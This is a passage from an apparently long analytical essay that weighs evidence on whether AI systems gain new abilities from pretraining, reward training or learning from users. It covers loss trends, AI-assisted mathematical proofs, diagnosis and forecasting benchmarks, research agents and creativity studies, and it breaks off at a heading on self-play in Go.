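Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports the figures below, which OpenAI measured on its own unpublished code. A lower loss is better. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
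| A model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

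This may be a temporary catch-up. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate may fall again when that research is used up. Even then, the results show that pretraining had not reached its limit. Anthropic's loss has also kept falling, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

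The flat part of OpenAI's curve is better evidence for the bet on checkable tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. It also warns that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

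A comparison of GPT-4o and o3 also supports this case. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. In the best fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

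The supply of data is the main reason to expect a slowdown. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Developers can't expand the supply of internet data, so progress could stall if artificial data is a poor substitute. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to expect that, and they think data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they tested.

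### From short, checkable tasks to long, ambiguous ones

None of this shows that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Patel writes that if the bet succeeds fully, a model sent to Texas in 1948 could give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, and one given $100 million in 2002 could build SpaceX.

There is good evidence that models can learn to handle longer tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It is one of the measures that Epoch AI found accelerating. This could happen without any new kind of skill. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its errors, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and almost never completes a 1,000-step one. If it improves to 99.9% a step, it completes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. A model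 that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better still. Amodei's remedy for poor performance on long contexts is to train on long contexts, but that costs more, and it implies that practice on short ones may not be enough.

The evidence is weaker for ambiguous tasks. Amodei said he was 90% confident of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years. He said his one fundamental doubt was about tasks nobody can easily check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he gave no measurements. Making such a discovery and writing a novel also test originality, so the case for training before release is stronger for ability than for creativity.

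### New models and old users

The two camps' positions overlap, because each new model learns partly from how people used earlier ones. Some developers train on records of use. A developer that didn't would still collect public web pages where people had posted code they wrote with AI, complaints about its mistakes and advice on avoiding them. In a comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a reader recommends publishing notes and documentation where developers will collect them, and calls this "true continual learning". According to the essay, if the 50 days between models shrank to a day or an hour, the process would be the same as continual learning for practical purposes.

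This makes it hard to tell whether a new model's gains come from training before release or from deployment. A higher score could come from better pretraining, more practice environments or lessons from millions of users. To separate them, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the traces of earlier use and once without.

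## The case that learning from users brings fit rather than new ability

Some people expect AI systems to learn from their users and fit them better, but doubt that this will take the systems beyond human ability. A legal assistant will learn how one firm likes its contracts, and a coding agent will stop suggesting software that the team has banned. Customers will pay for that, but somebody at the firm or on the team already knew everything the system learned.

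The argument has four steps. Users reward what they already recognise as good, so an idea ahead of its time goes unrewarded. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces now and then. Most use is routine and contains little that is new to the model. Great discoveries change the question being asked, and feedback on answers doesn't teach a model to do that. Different writers supply different steps, and most were writing about AI in general, not about learning from users.

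### What users can reward

Silver and Sutton's warning about expert judges applies to users too. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made the staff of a maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues rejected the idea. An AI system that had proposed it to them and learned from their ratings would have stopped proposing it. But the clinic's death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848, so a system that learned from deaths would have kept proposing it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay that largely agrees with Silver and Sutton, makes the broader point that an experiment's measurement or a treatment's effect can reveal errors that imitation can't.

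The reply works only if somebody records the outcome and connects it to the AI's advice. A chatbot's provider can learn at once whether a user liked an answer about back pain, but it rarely learns whether the pain went away. If providers train on whatever data is easiest to collect, they will mostly reward answers that users recognise as good.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* also objects that a reward reduces an event to one number. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why. A system that could learn from the explanation would learn faster, though a colleague can explain only what she already understands.

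### Building on rare successes

Training by reward can't strengthen something the model never does. Similarly, models learn the distribution of their training data, and the blog post *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis* argues that really new ideas are "out-of-distribution by definition", meaning unlike anything in that data. The post takes its title from Sutton's idea but is more pessimistic about AI.

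If a model has probability p of finding an idea on each attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 in a million and n = 1,000, that is about 0.1%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

Rewarding small successes can change this calculation. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. Its chance of getting all ten right in one go is one in ten billion. But if it earns a reward for each completed step and can start the next from there, it needs about ten tries a step, or 100 in all. This requires a way to reward early steps before anyone knows whether they lead to the discovery. A programmer's tests may do that, but in science a useful intermediate result can look worthless for years. Experiments are needed to find out how often training by reward builds abilities this way.

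The appeal to definition is weaker than it sounds. A proof can be new even when it uses only familiar rules of inference, so a model may give some probability to an idea that nobody has had. Even according to the post, a thousand copies of a professional-level researcher working in parallel might find remarkable ideas by exploring more possibilities.

### Nobody asks for the unexpected

Most people use AI for familiar kinds of tasks, such as writing cover letters, and a model that has already seen millions of cover letters won't learn much from another one. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) observes that benchmarks, training and deployment all reward answers to questions that someone else has posed.

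Even if only one session in 100,000 contains something new, a service with 10 million sessions a day gets 100 such sessions a day, or 36,500 a year. But the provider has to find them among more than three billion others, and they may have little in common. In many of them, the new information will be an expert's correction, which is new to the model but not to the expert. Only sessions in which the outcome surprised the expert too could take a model beyond human ability, and those are rarer still.

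The essayist Gwern Branwen has an economic explanation for the shortage. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), he asks why models that know so much had produced no major breakthrough, and suggests that they lack two faculties, learning and undirected thought. He calls frozen models amnesiacs and says he knows of nobody with severe amnesia who produced major new work. People also keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes have an idea unrelated to what they were doing, whereas a model runs only when prompted and works on that prompt.

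His remedy is a "day-dreaming loop":

1. The system picks two items at random from its memory.
2. A generator model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system saves the few good results, which become material for later combinations.

A memory of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million items make about 500 billion. Because each saved idea adds another n pairs, Branwen thinks the process would be hard to exhaust. This also addresses the worry about rare successes, since each find makes new ones possible. But nearly all the pairs are useless. He guesses from the human example that the background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work, and he doubts that many users would pay that for an occasional insight. He expects developers to pay for it instead and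 to train cheaper models on the results.

The proposal depends on the critic's ability to recognise good ideas. Branwen assumes that this is easier than having them, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one, but that is less certain for research. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) warns that even human reviewers disagree about novelty, so nobody should treat a single score as absolute. A critic that scores familiar ideas highly would fill the memory with them.

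Branwen's essay only partly supports the sceptics. He thinks the inability to learn may alone explain the lack of breakthroughs, which puts him close to Sutton. But he mostly means learning from the system's own thoughts, which a developer could run before release, without users. This process would count as learning from deployment only if the system worked on material from real use and retained what it found.

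### The good student and the researcher

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the best-known case that AI cannot question what it has learned. He was answering Amodei's prediction that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

He argues from his own experience. He got top marks at school and could guess what examiners would ask, but as a doctoral student he found he was a mediocre researcher. If something wasn't in a book, he could invent only minor variations on known theories. He concluded that a genius isn't a very good student scaled up. His example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun against everything he had been taught, or in machine-learning terms, against his whole training dataset.

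Wolf says models mostly do "manifold filling", or filling gaps between things people already know. Developers test them on hard questions with known answers and train them to be compliant assistants. He wants tests of whether a model can challenge its training data, make a general proposal from a tiny hint, or ask a question that opens a new line of research.

Wolf's historical evidence is only a handful of anecdotes. One is that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but Einstein did very well in the mathematics and physics sections. Wolf also says models won't produce scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward them for questioning what they know, so he doesn't claim that the limit is permanent.

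Learning from users seems unlikely to provide that reward. Someone who asks for help with a tax return doesn't want to hear that the concept of income is confused. Even in research, as *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* points out, the value of a question appears only when other researchers later take it up, while an answer can be checked against the truth. A system that learned over many years might receive that signal, but one that updates every few hours would have been updated many times before the signal arrived.

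Rewarding accurate predictions may not be enough either. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave seven AI agents initial observations and let them run experiments to discover the mechanism behind those observations. It scored each proposed mechanism on how well it predicted new measurements and whether it answered specialists' questions about what it should explain. The agents often predicted accurately but rarely gave meaningful insight. This is a problem for Javed's view that a machine could recognise a better way of thinking by its better predictions.

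### Whether the mathematics of 2026 answers Wolf

By late 2026, Wolf's claim that language models had generated no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts was out of date. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling the problem "arguably the best known problem" in its field. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the counterexample by brute force.

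These results also weaken the amnesia explanation. One of the July proofs came from a public version of GPT-5.6, which settled the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour without needing to learn from users.

In November, Levent Alpöge (Anthropic) and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go players in 2016. Before the proof, Wolf had written in a postscript that Move 37 was a straight-A student's answer to a question already posed by the rules of Go. He also predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. In his view, a paradigm shift would be equivalent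 to inventing Go or, in mathematics, connecting unrelated fields to open a fruitful new one.

So Wolf isn't changing his standard after the event, and by that standard solving a posed problem doesn't refute him. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture, so the model proved a consensus wrong, which is close to what Wolf asked for. But Erdős had already picked out the belief worth doubting, and asking a model to settle a conjecture already means asking it to consider that the conjecture may be false.

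The line between solving and posing problems is less clear than Wolf makes it, though. Physics World notes that posing problems takes a broader set of skills, but also that solving one sometimes requires new structures or tools. In Beijing Daily's *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), the mathematician Xi Nanhua recalls that some two thousand years after Euclid proved there are infinitely many primes, Euler proved it again with infinite series and so opened up analytic number theory. In Boden's terms, an answer found by exploring one space can create another.

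There is some evidence that AI's solutions contain ideas of this kind. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised a proven bound on the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. The November proof is harder to judge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search to a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of computer code with no paper to explain them. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only a residue. By that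 standard, the proof's importance depends on what people learn from it.

Many solutions contribute much less. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these held up when another model reviewed them. But some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a condition.

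### AI that poses its own questions

Direct tests of problem posing are more recent, and their results are mixed. An agent described in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) produced 665 research problems in differential geometry. Experts found many new and worth studying, but none was as exciting as the Poincaré conjecture. That is a demanding comparison, since hardly any mathematician has posed a problem that important.

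*PatternMiner* (2026) describes an agent that trains small models on a narrow mathematical task, studies how they solve it, and turns what it learns into conjectures. It then looks for counterexamples and attempts proofs. Starting from five problems in a well-known survey, the agent formulated and proved conjectures related to four of them. It often changed the question, which is evidence against the claim that AI only answers what people ask. But people chose the five problems, and the agent sometimes changed the question to a special case that was easier to prove.

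Choosing among questions may be the harder part. Cai Yunfeng, a mathematician quoted by Beijing Daily, says AI can try out conjectures but can't necessarily tell which ones deserve study. *HybridQuestion* (2026) found that AI agents largely agreed with experts about the top ten breakthroughs of 2025 but differed noticeably about the ten biggest questions for 2026, and it cites this as a reason to keep human judgement. Yet a system with an original sense of what matters would also disagree with the experts, so only later events can show who chose better.

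### What the sceptics predict

*Sutton's Big World Hypothesis* makes the boldest forecast, that AI will reach the level of a professional researcher and stop there. It says "there's no superhuman version of asking the right question". The post regards modern mathematics as increasingly like a sophisticated game, so mathematics is a poor test of this forecast. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) is less certain, but warns of a flood of incremental results, with real changes of framework becoming rarer.

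It also proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 to see whether it discovers special relativity. Wolf suggests a modern version, using a recent discovery that the model hasn't seen. Both tests are hard to run because traces of the answer can leak into the training data. For relativity, the judges would also have to decide what counts as the discovery, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* describes a more practical method, in which a system proposes questions using only evidence from before a cutoff date and judges compare them with later papers. This method favors questions that researchers soon took up, so it would miss one that was thirty years early.

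A model that passed such a test, or founded a field that mathematicians then adopted, would refute Wolf. But if all its training took place before release, it wouldn't refute the claim that learning from users brings fit rather than new ability. That claim would be refuted only if a system that had learned in use repeatedly beat a copy frozen at release on different kinds of problems that none of its users could solve. The frozen copy should get many attempts at each problem, since it might already be able to find the answer occasionally.

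## How current models compare with people

People who argue that AI must learn from deployment often start from the premise that current models are about as good as competent people, and frequently worse. Whether this is true depends on the task and on which people the models are compared with. By late 2026, AI had helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. In the same season, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them.

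### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at numbers with real part ½. If true, this limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

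Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof on 20 November 2026, in the programming language Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
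2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The proof is therefore correct, but it is still unclear how much of it to credit to Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he set the direction but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

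Alpöge gives one example for mathematicians. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on the corresponding problem for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity is hard to find for whole numbers, because it would mean something like differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of length 1,000. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

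Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have solved the problem alone. He points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and that the work relied on the proof checker Lean and more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Mathlib. Biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The point about checking is strong, but the comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model.

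An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much Alpöge's guidance helped. Anthropic reported in August that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to tackle the hypothesis. It failed, but improved a related bound. Alpöge's involvement may not have been the only change by November, however. Anthropic may have used a stronger model, and OpenAI's result on Stepanov determinants, whose announcement on 6 October begins Alpöge's timeline, may also have helped. A fair test would give the same model the same material without him. Alpöge had also used Claude Fable 5 to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Two such results from one mathematician may reflect his skill, his access to Anthropic's models, or both.

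Judged against the best person ever, which is the highest standard, the pair clearly succeeded where everyone else had failed. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But a person may have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, though by his own account it has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, one human mathematician could have proved the theorem alone.

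Claude's general mathematical ability came from training before release, and the proof came from weeks of search on a single problem. It isn't public whether Anthropic changed any weights during that search. Nothing in Alpöge's account suggests that Claude got the ideas by learning from earlier users.

The proof was one success among many. Williams counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October, though some contained mistakes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

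AI mathematics looks less impressive in work on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The new curves are discoveries, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so in Boden's terms they explored a space that a person had already opened.

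### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question that gives all the facts at the start, because the system has to decide what to find out. The evaluation also counted the estimated cost of the tests, so the system couldn't improve its diagnoses by ordering every test without raising that cost.

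The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, used difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of them. The human group, made up of generalists working alone with reference materials, was right in 36% (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). On a more typical set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the human group 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

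Specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, and the study tested neither. A family doctor would normally refer such a patient elsewhere. So the system beat working generalists by a wide margin at a task that is only partly theirs, and how it compares with a good hospital team is unknown. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

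A simulated patient also can't be frightened, forget a symptom or refuse a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients' health and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added a further gain. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So the ability came mostly from training before release, with some help from deliberation during each case. A hospital version could in principle learn from its patients' later outcomes, which would serve as a grounded reward, but these scores didn't depend on such learning.

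### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, so a model can't have read them in its training data. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

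| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The test could still have missed a modest difference, because scores vary so much from one question to the next. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, though professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

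Results from other contests are similar. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

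These results are a problem for Dwarkesh Patel's argument about tasks that nobody can rehearse. An election happens only once, yet models have become about as good as professionals at predicting such events. Another of Patel's examples was having a profitable day on the markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it. Patel could also reply that predicting an election is easier than winning one, because a forecaster doesn't have to persuade anyone and can practice on thousands of past questions with known answers.

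Alexander says that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. Its skill therefore comes mainly from training before release and search during the task. Learning from use would be unusually easy in forecasting, because every question eventually gets a definite answer. Developers haven't made public how many of the leading bots learn from their past forecasts.

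### Research tasks and paid work

OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work are the best recent evidence about longer and less tidy tasks. The November report OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finished a delegated research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time that a person would need:

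| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate of fatal errors would produce. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would become about 21%. The actual figure is 35%, which suggests that the agents repair some of their mistakes or that researchers choose carefully which long tasks to give them.

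Success also varied by the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. A 25% success rate would be too low for a human researcher to keep the job, though the comparison is indirect because OpenAI estimated how long a person would take but didn't measure how often a person would succeed.

Part of the improvement since March may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed. The rest probably came from newer models. The company hasn't disclosed how much those models learned from its own use of earlier ones.

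OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It added that people still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

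In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. The agents are valuable despite their failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical.

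Agents do much better when they can check their own progress. Import AI (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which an agent can run a program but can't read its code, and has to write its own version. AI systems have completed projects of this kind that would take a person about a week. The agent can compare its program with the original as often as needed. A researcher who asks an agent for a promising experiment can't give it an equally exact way to check its answer.

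Most paid work falls between those extremes. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and video production. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Common failures included incomplete work, damaged files and poor quality.

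That score is a baseline from 2025 and a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable. The design remains valuable because it tests for what matters to an employer, a finished piece of work that someone would pay for. A system can do most steps of such a project well and still score nothing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so old low scores and new high ones both need careful interpretation.

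### Creativity

The largest comparison of human and machine creativity appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. A team led by Karim Jerbi of the Université de Montréal compared GPT-4 and other models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents seven of them as vectors, lists of numbers that reflect how people use the words, and averages the distance over all 21 pairs:

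score = 100 × (1/21) × Σ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two vectors in a pair. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors and so add little to the score, while "cat" and "parliament" add more.

GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth did even better. The team also compared haiku, film synopses and very short stories. Models sometimes did better than the average person, but the most skilled human writers were clearly better than the models.

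The study tested models that were already old when it appeared, so the gap may since have closed, though general progress in AI doesn't guarantee that. Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta tested 14 models in 2025 and found no sign that creativity scores had improved over the previous 18 to 24 months. Every model beat the average person on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

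Both tasks measure novelty more than value. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary could do well on the first. The tasks also take minutes, whereas a scientist or novelist may develop an idea over years and abandon most of what they try.

Blind comparisons of fiction come closer to real creative work. In 2024, Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the prize-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles, and both wrote a short text for each of the 60. Critics and scholars judged the texts using criteria based on Boden's account of creativity, and Pron won easily. GPT-4 wrote more creatively from Pron's titles than from its own, so some of the originality in those texts came from Pron.

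In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, writers with postgraduate training in creative writing and three leading AI systems each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the systems worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers who didn't know the source strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After this training, the experts preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for fidelity to the author's style and by a smaller one for quality of writing.

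More training removed the weakness the models showed in the first round, so it was not a fixed limit. That training used finished books and no reactions from readers, so it wasn't learning from deployment. It also taught the models to imitate, and even the best possible passage in an existing author's style shows exploratory creativity at most, because the author had already invented the style.

Readers who compare two passages tend to judge them by standards they already hold, so these tests can't easily detect transformational creativity. Short passages also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot or a theme over 300 pages. And judging texts one at a time hides how much different models' answers resemble each other.

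### How far the premise holds

The premise that models are stuck near human level is false as a general statement. In mathematics, a model guided by an expert has done what no person had managed, and in simulated diagnosis, a system has far outperformed generalists. The premise is much closer to the truth for choosing research directions and writing original fiction, where the best people were still ahead in the latest comparisons. "Often mediocre" also fairly describes agents on some ordinary work, including coding tasks that OpenAI's agents failed three times in four.

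None of the clear successes is known to have depended on learning in deployment. Most of the ability came from training before release, and much of the rest came from long searches or deliberation during the task. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't pass human level until it learns in deployment. Such learning might still help with the tasks where models remain weak. Most of those tasks lack a quick and reliable check, so models may be weak at them because they lack real experience or because they had too little good practice before release.

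## Whether trial and error creates abilities or only sharpens them

Practice before release and learning from users both depend on training by reward. If this training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, neither will take it far beyond what it absorbed from human text. If the training can build new abilities, the limit is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from games, artificial puzzles and single research problems, where researchers can control what a system has seen.

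### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Even pure imitation can take a model past the people it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players choose the right move, and the rest split among six wrong ones, 10% each. A model that picks moves in the same proportions will be right 40% of the time. If it always plays the most common move instead, it will be right every time, even though most of the players it imitates were wrong.

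Programs control this choice with a setting called temperature, τ. Each option's new probability is usually proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its old probability, so nothing changes at τ = 1. In the chess example, the right move's probability rises to 73% at τ = 0.5 and to 98% at τ = 0.25.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models trained on written records of chess games from Lichess. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%.) At a temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

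Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model needs a low sampling temperature to outperform its best teacher. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the average of its teachers, which can't be better than the best of them. A low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that the teachers don't share. It can also combine the strengths of teachers who are each good at a different part of the game.

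But a vote keeps the mistakes that most teachers share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that picks the most likely move will always fall for it too. This may be why the third model failed to improve. Players' moves varied less in the data with the higher rating limits, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models.

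Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. The improvement came from large gains in a few positions, probably because the model avoided blunders. Zhang and colleagues caution that making fewer errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. So imitation can produce a player better than any of those it learned from, but this result gives no reason to expect new ideas from imitation.

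### Self-play in Go

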